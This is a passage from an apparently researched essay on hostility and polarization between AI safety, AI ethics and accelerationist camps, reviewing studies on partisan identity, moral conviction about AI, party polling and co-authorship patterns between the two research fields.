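A false belief that the other side is hostile can produce real hostility. Suppose a safety advocate wrongly thinks that ethics researchers despise people like her, so she turns down an invitation to a joint workshop. The organizers, who meant the invitation sincerely, may take her refusal as contempt and stop inviting safety advocates, which would give each side more reason to think badly of the other.

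Party supporters also misjudge the other side, but it is harder to find out why they feel hated. In *Why partisans feel hated*, Lees, Cikara and Druckman (2024) followed Americans through the 2020 presidential election. They separated the question of whether people who post more about politics on social media feel more hated than people who post less from the question of whether a person who starts posting more comes to feel more hated. For the factors they examined, the two kinds of comparison gave different answers. A survey showing that the most active AI campaigners feel the most hated would therefore not prove that campaigning made them feel that way.

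The AI factions might judge each other more accurately than voters do, because they are small and their members can read one another's papers and posts. In that case, much of the hostility they perceive would be real. But if they mostly see the rudest posts, they might judge each other even less accurately than voters do, and some of the perceived hostility would rest on a mistake that better information could correct.

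### Can an opinion become an identity?

Most of this research concerns political parties, while AI factions formed around opinions about a technology. The closest well-studied case is Britain's 2016 referendum on leaving the European Union. In 2015, fewer than 10% of people there named the EU as one of the two most important issues facing the country, and the labels "Leaver" and "Remainer" did not exist until the campaign. By September 2017, according to Hobolt and colleagues, 37% of people thought of themselves as Leavers and 38% as Remainers. About as many people identified with a political party as with a side in the referendum.

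Hobolt and colleagues look for three signs that a shared opinion has become such an identity: people define themselves by the opinion, they think better of their own side than of the other, and their loyalty affects their judgement of other things. They found all three in Britain. On a scale from 1 to 5, Remainers rated their own side 3.9 on average for being intelligent, open-minded and honest, and rated Leavers 2.4. For being selfish, hypocritical and closed-minded, they rated their own side 1.9 and Leavers 3.6. Only 45% of Leavers and 30% of Remainers would have been happy for their child to marry someone from the other side.

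Brexit also influenced judgements that had little to do with the EU. In January 2018, Leavers rated the past year's economy almost three-quarters of a point higher on a five-point scale than Remainers did, even after allowing for party loyalty. In another experiment, people chose between imaginary candidates to run the BBC. Remainers who supported Labour picked a fellow Remainer nearly 60% of the time and a Leaver less than 40%, other things being equal. People choosing a lodger showed a similar bias.

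The AI dispute shares some of these features. It cuts across party lines, as Brexit did, when only 35% of Leavers identified as Conservatives and 36% of Remainers as Labour supporters. Some people have also adopted a label for their views on AI, such as e/acc. Brexit also shows that hostility can grow quickly around a question few people had cared about.

Hobolt and colleagues think the referendum and the debate around it were necessary to create the Brexit divide, though not sufficient. They warn that most disputes over issues won't produce a similar divide, because few people usually care deeply about any single issue. Nobody has held a national vote on AI that forced everyone to choose one of two sides. There are also at least three AI factions, and their alliances shift, so a member of one has no single opponent to define themselves against.

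The comparison with Brexit may work better for committed members of the factions than for the public. Most voters did not work on Brexit for a living, but an AI safety researcher may owe a job, a grant and many friendships to one faction, and so has more reason to make the opinion part of their identity. The researcher may also meet opponents at conferences and learn that they are reasonable, which could weaken the hostility.

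### Does dislike change what people do?

People can express contempt in a survey and still behave decently. Tappin and McKay (2019), in *Moral Polarization and Out-Party Hostility in the US Political Context*, tested this in two studies with a combined 1,354 American party supporters. Each participant belonged to a group of three from their own party, matched with three people from the other party, and chose one of three options:

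- $5 for themselves and nothing for anyone else;
- $2.50 for each member of their own group, including themselves;
- $2.50 for each of the six players.

In two studies by Tappin and McKay, participants could deny their political opponents money, even though letting them have it would have cost the participants' own side nothing. Participants thought much worse of the moral character of the other party's voters than of their own party's, but only 17% in the first study and 15% in the second made this hostile choice. In both studies, 58% chose to benefit everybody. In Tappin and McKay's models, the chance of the hostile choice was 8% for people who saw no moral difference between the parties and 17% to 21% for people who saw the largest possible difference. People with more moral contempt tended to be more spiteful, but most people with a great deal of contempt still weren't spiteful. The stakes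 were small, though, and participants didn't have to meet their opponents or answer to their own side.

*Does Affective Polarization Undermine Democratic Norms or Accountability?* (Broockman, Kalla and Westwood, 2023) is a more serious challenge to the idea that dislike damages politics. It reports five experiments with 12,341 people in total. In four of them, participants played three rounds of a trust game as the second player, believing that the first player supported the other party. Some had a partner who trusted them with a large share of the money, and others had one who sent nothing. The fifth used a different method, which included asking people to think about a friend from the other party.

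Being trusted made participants feel much warmer towards the other party and more comfortable about mixing with its supporters. It did not change their support for democratic norms, their loyalty to their own party's politicians or their readiness to adopt those politicians' positions. In one experiment, participants read about either the party-line votes or the bipartisan votes of a real member of Congress from their own party. Those who had been made to feel warmer towards the other party were no keener on bipartisanship. Broockman and colleagues argue that when people make actual political choices, they have things to consider, such as a candidate's policies or the state of the economy, that are more relevant than their general feelings about a party.

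Their experiments mainly reduced dislike and measured the results immediately, so they can't rule out that rising hostility does harm, or that years of it erode people's trust in institutions. The United States may also be unusual. The University of Bergen describes a 2026 study of nine democracies in which researchers told some participants that supporters of opposing parties have a lot in common and asked them to list three similarities. In six of the countries, this warmed feelings towards opponents by 3 to 10 points out of 100. Across the nine countries, these participants became less willing to discriminate against opponents and more supportive of everyone's democratic rights, but neither change appeared in the United States.

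The evidence is weaker for the university's claim that people also became more willing to compromise. The overall change was not statistically significant, and support for compromise rose in Sweden but fell in Italy.

Dislike probably matters most where cooperation depends on personal choices, such as whom researchers write papers with or invite to workshops. In several of these experiments, warmer feelings made people more willing to associate with opponents. Campaign groups that dislike each other can still support the same bill if each wants it to pass. If a group opposes the bill because it violates a moral conviction, friendlier relations may not change its position. Efforts to improve relations between AI factions could therefore lead to more joint papers without making anyone accept a weaker law.

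## How far has AI become a moral issue?

Research on moral conviction and political hostility is relevant to the AI dispute only if people see AI as a question of right and wrong. Most Americans don't oppose using AI, but most of those who oppose it say no benefit would change their minds.

The main evidence comes from *The Moralization of Artificial Intelligence*, a working paper by the psychologist Victória Oldemburgo de Mello and colleagues. The newest of its several versions draws on news headlines, surveys and a test of behaviour.

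### Headlines, surveys and a grading task

The researchers first measured moral language in American news headlines from 2018 to 2024. They found about as much of it in headlines about AI as in those about genetically modified organisms (GMOs) and vaccines, two technologies with a long history of moral opposition. Marginal Revolution's *The moralization of artificial intelligence* reprints the team's summary, which counts 69,890 headlines and ranks AI above both. Moral language about AI rose most sharply within weeks of ChatGPT's launch in late 2022. Headlines are only indirect evidence of public feeling, because editors choose them, and a headline can report someone else's accusation.

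The surveys asked representative samples of Americans about several uses of AI, including art, chatbots, legal tools and romantic companions. Between 6% and 44% of participants opposed AI outright. The researchers then looked for three signs that an opponent's objection was moral: keeping the objection even if what they opposed proved safe and beneficial (consequence insensitivity), believing that a little of it is as wrong as a lot (quantity insensitivity), and believing that it is wrong everywhere (universalism). Most opponents showed all three signs.

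Most opponents of a given use of AI are consequence insensitive, but opponents are a minority of the public. If 44% of people oppose a use and just over half of them are consequence insensitive, that group is about 22% of the public. If only 6% oppose it, the group is about 3%.

The researchers also examined whether people judge each use of AI separately. They used structural equation modelling, a statistical method that tests whether a few hidden causes could explain a pattern of answers. A single factor fitted best, meaning that people who moralized one use of AI tended to moralize the others too. The researchers take this as evidence of a general moral sentiment about AI, but a general belief could produce the same pattern. For example, someone who believes technology companies can't be trusted has a reason to object to both their chatbots and their legal tools.

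Finally, the researchers invited some participants back, 75 days after one survey and 573 days after another, and gave them a grading task in which using AI would benefit them. Participants whose earlier moralization scores were one standard deviation above average (higher than about 84% of people, if scores follow a bell curve) used AI 42% less than those with average scores.

This is the strongest result because it concerns what people did long after stating their views, and somewhat to their own disadvantage. The correlation alone doesn't show that moral conviction held them back, since people who moralize AI may also be less used to working with it.

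### How the paper's claims changed

In an early version of the paper, most opponents disregarded risks and benefits in only three of the four uses: art, companionship and legal tools. A later version, which also had two studies, reported the result for opponents in general, without limiting it to those three uses.

The early version concluded that moral attitudes to AI come first and shape the reasons people give afterwards. The newest version concludes more cautiously that resistance to AI is "partly moral in nature", which is easier to defend. The summary that Marginal Revolution reprinted is much bolder. It uses the line "You're watching someone feel" to describe a person who gives one practical reason after another for opposing AI, each of which fails under mild scrutiny.

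Michael Inzlicht, whose lab produced the paper, has called AI "normal technology" and complained that otherwise smart people lose their minds when somebody praises it. He made these remarks when introducing an essay by Oldemburgo de Mello (2026), *AI's Fiercest Critics Are Opting Out of the Conversations That Matters Most*. His views don't undermine the data, but they are a reason to look closely at the inference from the data to the conclusion.

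### Is a fixed objection just a gut feeling?

Suppose an illustrator opposes image generators because companies trained them on artists' work without permission. Telling her the pictures are cheap, beautiful and harmless doesn't answer her objection, because the artists still didn't agree to the training. She would count as consequence insensitive, as would someone who opposes sweatshops no matter how good the clothes are. Objections about labour or dignity can work the same way. For example, a person might think a defendant is owed a human judge, even if software would make fewer mistakes.

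A better test would remove the stated reason for an objection instead of adding benefits. Researchers could ask the illustrator to imagine that every artist had consented and been paid. If she dropped her objection, consent was her reason. If she kept objecting and found a new reason each time researchers removed the old one, she would more plausibly be rationalizing an intuition.

The best evidence for rationalization is that people who moralized AI typically defended their position in practical terms, although they had said that practical improvements wouldn't change it. But people can have several reasons for a view, and may give a stranger the one they expect to be most persuasive. Others may doubt that the improvements are possible. Someone who can't believe that an AI companion would ever be safe, for example, may be picturing an unsafe one when they say that safety wouldn't change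 their view.

Oldemburgo de Mello has since taken up this problem in her essay *Some Things Are Not Negotiable. Is AI One of Them?* (2026). According to Inzlicht's introduction, she accepts that a principled rejection of AI could be reasonable, then asks whether it is, given what is known about AI and moralization.

Research on weapons offers a more neutral way to describe such objections. *Beyond Killer Robots* (2026), a study of attitudes to military AI in nine countries, measured principled opposition by asking people whether they agreed with three statements, including that machines should never make life-and-death decisions without human control. It distinguishes this from opposition based on consequences, such as harm to civilians, which it says would have to be measured with questions that vary those consequences.

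Simon Friis and James Riley of Harvard Business School varied one such consequence, how well AI performs. They surveyed 2,357 American adults about 940 occupations, according to the Harvard Business School AI Institute's *Drawing the Line on AI Usage in the Workplace*. Participants rated a sample of occupations twice, once assuming current AI and once assuming AI that did the job better and more cheaply than people. The share of occupations that the public supported automating rose from 30% to 58%.

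The public considered another 12% of occupations off-limits to AI however well it performed, according to the abstract reproduced in *Are some applications of AI repugnant?* (2026). That leaves about 30% that the public neither supported automating nor ruled out. On a scale of moral repugnance from 1 to 7, automating clergy scored 5.91 and file clerks 2.17.

These results seem to conflict with the finding that most opponents of AI would not change their minds. This may be partly because Friis and Riley measured the whole public's opinion about each job, while Oldemburgo de Mello and colleagues looked only at people who already opposed a use of AI. The questions also differed, and people may say that nothing would change their minds but still give a higher rating when someone describes a better machine.

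### Five qualities that make a use of AI acceptable

Eriksson, Karlsson and colleagues (2025) took a different approach in *Public Acceptance of Various Ways to Use and Treat AI*, asking what people find wrong with particular uses of AI. They surveyed 589 Americans about 100 uses. Each participant saw 12, ticked which of five qualities applied to each one (risky, beneficial, dishonest, unnatural, or reducing accountability), and then rated how acceptable it was from 1 to 7.

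The researchers predicted each use's average acceptability from the share of people who ticked each of five qualities, using a model fitted to the other 99 uses so as not to overstate its accuracy. The five qualities explained 91.4% of the variance, while risk and benefit alone explained 69.6%. Letting AI decide whether to launch nuclear weapons got the lowest rating, 1.31. Of the people who judged it, 94% called it risky and 8% saw a benefit, but 62% also called it unnatural and 64% thought it reduced accountability.

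The 91.4% figure concerns why some uses are more acceptable than others on average, not why one person accepts a use that another rejects. Only 36.7% of the variance in individual judgements came from systematic differences between uses.

People may also say that a use of AI has bad qualities because they already dislike it. To check this, Eriksson and colleagues measured each quality separately among people who accepted a use and people who rejected it, then averaged the two measurements. The qualities still explained 46.6% of the variance, so prior dislike probably doesn't account for the whole result.

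This study makes it harder to dismiss moral objections to AI as mere feelings. People can explain and defend objections based on dishonesty or lost accountability, and these objections can remain even when a use is safe and beneficial. Unnaturalness looks more like an intuition, and it was also among the strongest predictors. The public's moral objections therefore probably include both reasons and intuitions.

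The results are compatible with a single factor behind people's attitudes. Nearly everyone may rate an AI with nuclear weapons lower than an AI that drafts emails, while some people rate both lower than others do.

People who accepted a use of AI and people who rejected it largely agreed about which uses were risky (their ratings correlated at 0.69), but agreed much less about which were beneficial (0.20). The AI factions may be different, since how dangerous advanced AI is is one of their main disagreements.

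### What these studies leave out

All of this research measured what the general public thinks of using AI, not the convictions of safety advocates, accelerationists or ethics researchers. Views on using AI may also be a poor guide to views on its risks. A safety advocate might use a chatbot all day and still think it wrong to race towards machines that nobody can control, while an illustrator who refuses to use an image generator might have no opinion about the risk of human extinction.

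Insensitivity to consequences may also be a poor test of moral conviction in these groups. Many safety advocates would welcome very powerful AI if someone proved it safe, so their objection depends on consequences, but they can still hold a moral conviction that gambling with other people's lives is wrong. Accelerationists also argue from consequences when they say that delay leads to deaths. Survey researchers who counted a view as a moral conviction only if it ignored consequences would miss many such convictions on both sides.

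Moralized support for AI has also received less attention in these studies than moralized opposition, although accelerationists' accusations depend on it. Verasight's *Most Americans land in the middle on whether AI is moral* provides a rough measure of both. From 28 February to 6 March 2025, Verasight asked 1,000 adults "how much do you think AI (artificial intelligence) is moral", on a scale from 1 (extremely immoral) to 7 (extremely moral). About 39% chose the midpoint, 36% leaned towards immoral and 25% towards moral.

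Researchers could learn which of the factions' disagreements are moral by asking members the standard questions about moral conviction for specific proposals, such as a pause in development or a federal law that overrides state laws.

### Do Americans' views of AI divide by party?

If AI became a partisan issue, the existing hostility between Democrats and Republicans could extend to AI safety. Polls from the autumn of 2026 show that AI had not become a strongly partisan issue. Democrats were more worried than Republicans, but majorities of both wanted more caution.

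*Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) reports an AP-NORC poll of 2,140 adults, and *Ahead of the Midterms, Most Americans Want More Regulation of AI* (Agsten and Bruine de Bruin, 2026) reports a survey of 2,980. The other results in the table come from Navigator Research's *More Anxious than Hopeful, Most Americans Want More Regulation of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) and from *Trump and AI*, a poll of 1,007 likely voters that deserves less weight because its pollster is not named.

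| View | Date in 2026 | Democrats | Republicans | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The government is doing too little to regulate AI | October | 86% | 68% | Agsten and Bruine de Bruin |
| AI needs more regulation | October | 74% | 61% | Navigator Research |
| AI in the US is developing too quickly | 24–28 September | 76% | 54% | Labow |
| Safety, when asked "Which do you prioritize most when it comes to AI?" | 15–16 September | 80% | 73% | *Trump and AI* |
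| Approve of Donald Trump's handling of AI policy | 15–16 September | 4% | 40% | *Trump and AI* |

The party gap was 7 to 22 points on the questions about AI itself and 36 points on the question about Trump. A proposal's sponsor may therefore divide voters more than its content does, though one weak poll can't establish that.

Democrats and Republicans in the AP-NORC poll were about equally likely to want the government to prioritize keeping AI under human control, protecting workers and promoting innovation. They differed more over environmental harm and competition with other countries. *China Fears Drive Polarization On AI Regulations* (Goddard, 2026) describes a similar result in a Politico poll, in which 63% saw a real possibility that AI could destroy humanity, but respondents were split over whether to slow down and risk falling behind other countries. Trump voters were especially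 keen to keep the lead.

Liking AI doesn't make people oppose rules for it, so accelerationists can't assume that enthusiastic users share their politics. Navigator Research found that 57% of people who love AI wanted more regulation, and Agsten and Bruine de Bruin found that 73% of daily AI users thought the government was doing too little.

None of these polls measured moral conviction, and people who tell a pollster they want more AI regulation may not care enough to vote on it. But AI is becoming more important to voters. The share who named it among the five issues the president and Congress should focus on rose from 7% in December 2025 to 21% in October 2026, although 61% named inflation and the cost of living. In the AP-NORC poll, 39% trusted neither party to handle AI well, and those who preferred one party were almost evenly split. Voters could still divide over AI, as Britons did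 over the European Union, which few of them cared much about a year before the referendum.

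## Why do AI safety and AI ethics researchers rarely work together?

Researchers who study the dangers of AI have split into camps, though the American public has not. Safety and ethics researchers both want AI companies to be more careful, yet they seldom write papers together, and most papers in each field never discuss the other. Some have also traded accusations in public for years. Researchers who use different methods and attend different conferences might ignore one another without any ill will, so the accusations may not explain the separation.

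### From peace proposals to open dispute

People tried to reconcile the two fields well before ChatGPT. In *Reconciliation between factions focused on near-term and long-term artificial intelligence* (2018), Seth Baum, who studies catastrophic risks, argued that whether researchers wanted AI to benefit society mattered more than whether they worried about near-term or long-term AI, and that those who wanted this could support one another's work. In *Bridging near- and long-term concerns about AI* (2019), Stephen Cave and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh urged both sides to study the connections between their concerns.

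*AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020), a research agenda from the safety side, describes one such connection. Unfair or unaccountable AI systems do not threaten human survival today, but if AI comes to affect the whole world, whether people govern it ethically could affect human survival, much as badly governed institutions already endanger the public.

The main complaint in the later quarrel, that stories about superintelligence distract from pressing problems, also predates ChatGPT. Experts interviewed for *Expert views about missing AI narratives* shared this worry. One pointed out that such stories are vivid and easy to tell, which doesn't make them a good guide to where the greatest risk lies.

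The dispute reached a wide public in March 2023, when the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on catastrophic risks, published the open letter *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023). Its signatories asked all AI companies to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months, and asked governments to impose a moratorium if the companies refused. By early May the letter had more than 27,000 signatures. Ó hÉigeartaigh and Häggström both signed it.

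Much of the letter could have come from an ethics researcher. It proposed outside audits, watermarks on synthetic media, liability for harm and new regulators, and it warned of propaganda and job losses as well as loss of control over AI. The first work in its notes, which were in alphabetical order, was "On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots" (2021), a critique of large language models by Emily Bender, Timnit Gebru, Angelina McMillan-Major and Margaret Mitchell. Gebru had lost her job at Google after a dispute over that paper.

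The four authors responded within days. They agreed with several of the letter's recommendations, some of which they had made themselves, but objected to its "fearmongering and AI hype" (Fox Business, *Tech experts slam letter calling for AI pause that cited their research*). In *Statement from the listed authors of Stochastic Parrots*, published by the DAIR Institute, which Gebru founded, they attributed AI's harms to the people and corporations that deploy it and argued that regulators should therefore concentrate on transparency, accountability and exploitative labour practices. They also objected to the Future of Life Institute as a longtermist organization. Longtermism is the view that the effects of our actions on the distant future matter enormously, perhaps more than anything else.

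Mitchell also objected on moral grounds, saying in Reuters' *AI experts disown Musk-backed campaign citing their research* that ignoring active harms "is a privilege that some of us don't have". She also thought the letter's priorities benefited supporters of the institute, whose major donors included the Musk Foundation.

The two sides shared several remedies and even a bibliography, but they didn't campaign together. One reason was distrust of the people behind the letter. The four authors would also have objected to the letter whoever had written it, because they thought that talk of powerful digital minds makes the machine look responsible for harms that its builders should answer for. Adding a paragraph about bias would not have met that objection.

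### The TESCREAL critique

Gebru and the philosopher Émile Torres soon coined the name TESCREAL for the ideology they objected to. The DAIR Institute's *TESCREAL* dates the term to 2023 and expands the acronym as transhumanism, extropianism, singularitarianism, cosmism, rationalist ideology, effective altruism and longtermism. Most of these movements expect technology to transform humanity. According to the paper presented in the DAIR Institute's *The TESCREAL Bundle*, the ideas motivating the attempt to build artificial general intelligence (AI that can match people at most mental work) are rooted in Anglo-American eugenics.

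As Häggström summarizes Torres's view, safety advocates and accelerationists come from the same movements and want the same future. Safety advocates may call for a slowdown now, but they will join the race to build superintelligence once they believe they can control it. On this view, an ethics researcher who allies with them is helping a future opponent.

Brennan, in *The “TESCREAL” Bungle*, objects that someone can hold one of the seven TESCREAL ideologies without the others, and doubts that the label explains much. Globaia's summary of the original TESCREAL paper includes a similar caveat that not everyone associated with these ideologies holds all the views described, and that many people who work on AI don't know how close they are to them. On this reading, the paper's claim is about what drives the race to build general AI. Even if it is correct, an ethics researcher could learn very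 little from it about what a particular safety researcher believes.

Häggström accuses Gebru and Torres of quoting Geoffrey Hinton misleadingly, a more serious charge than overgeneralizing. They quote his comparison of superintelligence with bias but cut the last fourteen words, in which he calls bias urgent too, so he appears not to care about present harms.

Even an accurate family tree wouldn't show whether AI can escape human control. It is more relevant to trust, since people deciding whether to join a coalition have good reason to ask what its members will want later. Häggström admits that some of the evidence on trust counts against him, because talk of slowing AI down was close to taboo among safety advocates until about 2022. He now avoids longtermist arguments in public debate, reasoning that if AI might kill everyone alive today within years, nobody needs to care about people a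 million years from now to take the danger seriously.

The critique that the AI safety field descends from eugenics probably makes joint work harder by turning it into a moral question. Researchers who accept the critique may think it is wrong to co-author any paper with safety researchers, while those who only think a particular safety proposal is misguided can still collaborate on a narrower topic.

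The argument has continued since. *Measuring the Machine* (2026) says it is strongly evident on social media, at conferences and in public wagers between researchers, and compares it to a snake eating its own tail. When Hinton and others signed a later statement against superintelligence, the technology critic who wrote Disconnect's *Generative AI is a societal disaster* called the signatories "a varied cast of idiots".

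### How often do they write together?

A few people do most of the public quarrelling, so it is a poor guide to how a whole field behaves. Roytburg and Miller (2025), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, studied who writes papers with whom. They collected 102,329 papers published from 2020 to 2025 at twelve conferences on machine learning, language processing, and AI safety and ethics. They searched these for 114 safety terms and 102 ethics terms, then used a language model to discard papers that weren't mainly about either field, which left 6,442.

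Roytburg and Miller scored each paper by dividing the number of safety terms it matched by the total number of terms it matched. A score of 1 counted as pure safety (2,874 papers), 0 as pure ethics (2,959 papers), and anything in between as mixed (only 609 papers). They scored each author in the same way, by combining the scores of the author's papers.

In a co-authorship network of the 4,564 authors with at least two papers, 83.1% of links joined members of the same group, a measure called homophily. Among links involving a safety researcher, 73.5% were with another safety researcher. The figure for ethics researchers was 68.2%.

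An example with 100 links between the fields shows how the three percentages fit together. There must be about 277 links within safety, since 277 / (277 + 100) = 73.5%, and about 214 within ethics, since 214 / (214 + 100) = 68.2%. Overall homophily is then (277 + 214) / (277 + 214 + 100) = 491 / 591 = 83.1%. If these authors had chosen their collaborators without regard to field, overall homophily would have been about 50%.

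These data are puzzling because the reconstruction has no category for mixed authors, who make up 51% of the network (2,328 people). It classifies every link as within safety, within ethics, or between the two.

Roytburg and Miller most likely calculated homophily by putting each mixed author in whichever field that author leaned towards. They can't have simply left mixed authors out. If a pure safety author and a pure ethics author write a paper together, its terms count towards both authors' scores, so at least one of them stops being pure. Two pure authors from opposite fields can therefore never be linked, and homophily without mixed authors would be 100%.

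If so, 83.1% means that people who lean towards safety or ethics mostly write with others who lean the same way. Roytburg and Miller make the stronger claim that four in five collaborations are between authors who work exclusively in one field.

The scoring method also raises the measured homophily. Co-authors share at least one paper, and its terms make their scores more alike whatever else they work on. Roytburg and Miller tested their result by randomly shuffling the field labels among authors, but this also breaks the link between co-authors' scores, so the test can't show how much of the 83.1% comes from the scoring.

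Many of the mixed authors may not work in both fields. The list of safety terms includes "testing" and "validation", and the ethics list includes "transparency". A fairness researcher who mentions validation in one abstract therefore counts as a mixed author, even if they have never spoken to a safety researcher. This is more likely to happen to people who write more papers, which helps explain why 51% of the authors in the network are mixed but only 9.5% of the papers are. Other mixed authors presumably do work on both subjects, but the percentages don't show how many.

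Roytburg and Miller's best-known finding is that 5% of papers carry over 85% of the connections between the fields, but their detailed results concern authors. The best-connected 5% of authors lie on 88.1% of the shortest co-authorship chains between a safety researcher and an ethics researcher. When Roytburg and Miller shuffled the safety and ethics labels, the top 5% still lay on 86.4%. People with many co-authors lie on most of the shortest chains in this network however one divides it, so the high concentration is weak evidence about the split itself, including whether a few individuals hold the two fields together.

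They also calculated how many pairs of authors a short chain connects.

| Longest chain allowed | Two safety researchers | Two ethics researchers | One of each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 links | 4.1% | 2.3% | 1.8% |
| 5 links | 23.6% | 15.0% | 16.9% |
| 7 links | 40.0% | 29.5% | 33.8% |

The two fields show some separation, since 16.9% of pairs with one researcher from each field are within five links of each other, compared with 21.5% when the field labels are shuffled. However, an ethics researcher is slightly more likely to be within five links of a given safety researcher than of a given ethics researcher. Ethics researchers seem to be scattered, and the two fields look more like loosely connected parts of one network than two separate networks.

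The study covers only conference proceedings, so it misses preprints and company reports, where a good deal of safety research appears. It also misses researchers who use each other's work without writing papers together.

### What do they write about each other?

Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh examined this in 3,555 papers. They took the ethics papers from that field's two main conferences, AIES and FAccT. Safety has no such conferences, so they gathered the safety papers from an existing collection and the websites of 35 laboratories and researchers.

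A language model, GPT-6 Luna, gave each paper two scores from 1 to 4. Engagement measures how directly a paper discusses the other field's positions or the tension between the fields. Integration measures how far it brings the two fields' concerns together. Counting 3 and 4 as high and 1 and 2 as low gives four combinations, or modes, shown here for the 3,536 papers whose full text was available.

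| Mode | Engagement / integration | What the paper does | Papers | Share of ethics papers | Share of safety papers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Disengagement | low / low | Ignores the other field or mentions it in passing | 3,373 | 96.0% | 94.8% |
| Compartmentalized coexistence | low / high | Includes both fields' concerns but avoids their disagreements | 72 | 1.4% | 2.7% |
| Critical bridging | high / high | Faces the disagreements and looks for joint work | 59 | 1.2% | 2.1% |
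| Radical confrontation | high / low | Rejects or tries to discredit the other field's approach | 32 | 1.5% | 0.3% |

Most of the papers (95.4%) are disengaged from the other field. Confrontation is rare, and 26 of the 32 confrontational papers come from ethics. Among papers that mention the other field, 5.5% of ethics papers confront it, compared with 0.9% of safety papers. Ethics papers are also more likely than safety papers to ignore the other field completely (75% compared with 60%).

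This matches Häggström's impression that most of the open criticism comes from ethics researchers, and it is better evidence than one partisan's impression. But it doesn't show that ethics researchers are more hostile. Criticizing other people's assumptions is a normal part of their work, whereas researchers writing about how to make a model robust have little reason to do it. Safety researchers may also express their contempt elsewhere. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh warn that their data may miss social media and forums such as LessWrong, where much of the safety community's conversation takes place.

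Some confrontational papers dispute claims without attacking people. One paper cited as confrontational argues that fears of losing control of AI assume abilities that deployed systems often lack. A researcher could make that argument politely.

AI safety and AI ethics researchers engage with each other most over whose values an AI system should follow. Moral reasoning about AI appears in 31% of both the bridging and the confrontational papers but only 10% of the disengaged ones, so the topic apparently leads to both collaboration and dispute. Making systems robust against attack is a subject of 20% of the disengaged papers and none of the bridging or confrontational ones.

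Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh also had a second model, GPT-6.1 Sol, record the positions that the 163 papers outside the disengaged group took on particular risks and remedies. Of 1,254 recorded positions, 71% endorsed the risk or remedy, 26% accepted it with conditions and 1.4% contested it. Even papers that engage with the other field's concerns rarely reject a specific risk or remedy outright.

These results depend heavily on language models. To check the scores, Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh read 272 papers themselves and measured their agreement with the model using Cohen's kappa, which is 0 when two raters agree no more than chance would predict and 1 when they agree perfectly. At first, kappa was only 0.48 for engagement and 0.38 for integration. They then read the model's written explanations wherever they disagreed with it and changed their own scores if the explanations persuaded them. This raised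 kappa to 0.68 and 0.62, but the later figures are not an independent check. No person separately checked the model's record of what the papers endorsed or contested.

The count of 59 bridging papers is especially uncertain because the check covered only 100 randomly chosen papers out of the well over 3,000 that the model had classified as disengaged. If the model misclassified just 3% of those papers, it missed about 100 that engage with the other field. Even then, more than nine in ten papers would be disengaged, so the broad result would hold.

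### Is the silence hostile?

Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh define disengagement as a deliberate refusal to discuss the tensions between the fields, but the scoring can only detect that the discussion is missing, not why. A team that tests image classifiers on corrupted photographs has no particular reason to write about predictive policing, and researchers studying gig workers' pay have no reason to discuss runaway superintelligence. Many of the 3,373 papers probably lack this discussion because their topics don't call for it.

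Training and methods also keep researchers apart. Roytburg and Miller explain that when a system goes wrong, safety researchers tend to look for a badly specified goal, while ethics researchers look for historical injustice that the system has absorbed and spread. Safety researchers attack a model to find its worst failures, while ethics researchers audit how it treats different groups. Engineers also complain that demands for justice or inclusion are hard to turn into changes to a model. Each of these differences makes a joint paper more work, even for researchers who get along.

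AI safety and AI ethics researchers publish in different places and rely on different funders. Much safety funding comes from donors connected to effective altruism, while the Ford and MacArthur foundations have supported ethics organizations such as Gebru's institute. Separate funding gives researchers little reason to collaborate and some reason to stress what sets their field apart. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh suspect that funding, lobbying and similar pressures may be the main cause of radical confrontation, but they didn't study these pressures. *Measuring the Machine* accepts that money and competition contribute but calls it simplistic to blame them alone.

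Hostility could still affect cooperation without showing up in publication databases, which don't record abandoned collaborations. In a 2024 summary of their argument, Bristow and colleagues maintain that the perceived conflict affects how much people working on AI can trust one another and collaborate. They add that even without any dislike, researchers who agree with the other side may keep quiet because each believes that nobody else in their own community does.

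Researchers could separate these causes by measuring homophily between two neighbouring fields that have never quarrelled, such as computer security and the study of how people use computers. If those fields were just as separate, the conflict between safety and ethics would explain little. They could also ask safety and ethics researchers whom they had declined to work with, and why. Neither of the two studies of published papers did either, so they show that the fields are separate but not that moral conflict separated them. Different subjects and methods probably explain most of the separation, because so much of it involves topics the fields have no reason to quarrel over. Hostility is more likely to matter on topics that both fields study, such as whose values an AI system should follow.

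### Does talk of extinction distract from present harms?

The most persistent charge against safety advocates is that their warnings draw attention and resources away from people AI is already hurting. This charge moralizes the dispute more than a disagreement about probabilities could, because if the charge is true, safety advocates do harm by succeeding.

In *Scientific American*, Alex Hanna and Emily Bender argue that the real threat from AI is wrongful arrests, deepfake pornography, wage theft by automated management, and discrimination in housing and health care. The editors of *Nature* took a similar position in a 2023 editorial and, according to *Big bang, low bar*, called narratives about existential risk fearmongering and "not constructive".

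*Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues, 2025) breaks down the argument that talk of extinction distracts from present harms. Its premises are that such talk increases hype and investment, lets technology executives dominate policy debates while they push for self-regulation, allows companies to steer public discussion towards the future, and leads politicians to legislate for hypothetical systems.

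They find the first step unproven. Investment in generative AI grew almost eightfold from 2022 to 2023, reaching $25.2 billion, but the success of ChatGPT could explain both the investment and the alarm. Extra money could also pay for work on present harms. Executives signed the best-known statement on extinction, but so did academics and others with no company to promote. These objections are fair, but they show only that the charge lacks evidence, not that it is false. Risto Uuk works for the Future of Life Institute, which published the pause letter.

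Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested one version of the charge with experiments. They recruited 10,800 people online: 3,000 Americans in February 2024, 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons in May, and 4,800 Americans in June. Some participants read five headlines, each with a short introduction, about AI as a catastrophic threat. Others read about its immediate harms or its benefits, and a control group read nothing. To keep the tone the same across groups, the researchers had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of the New York Times.

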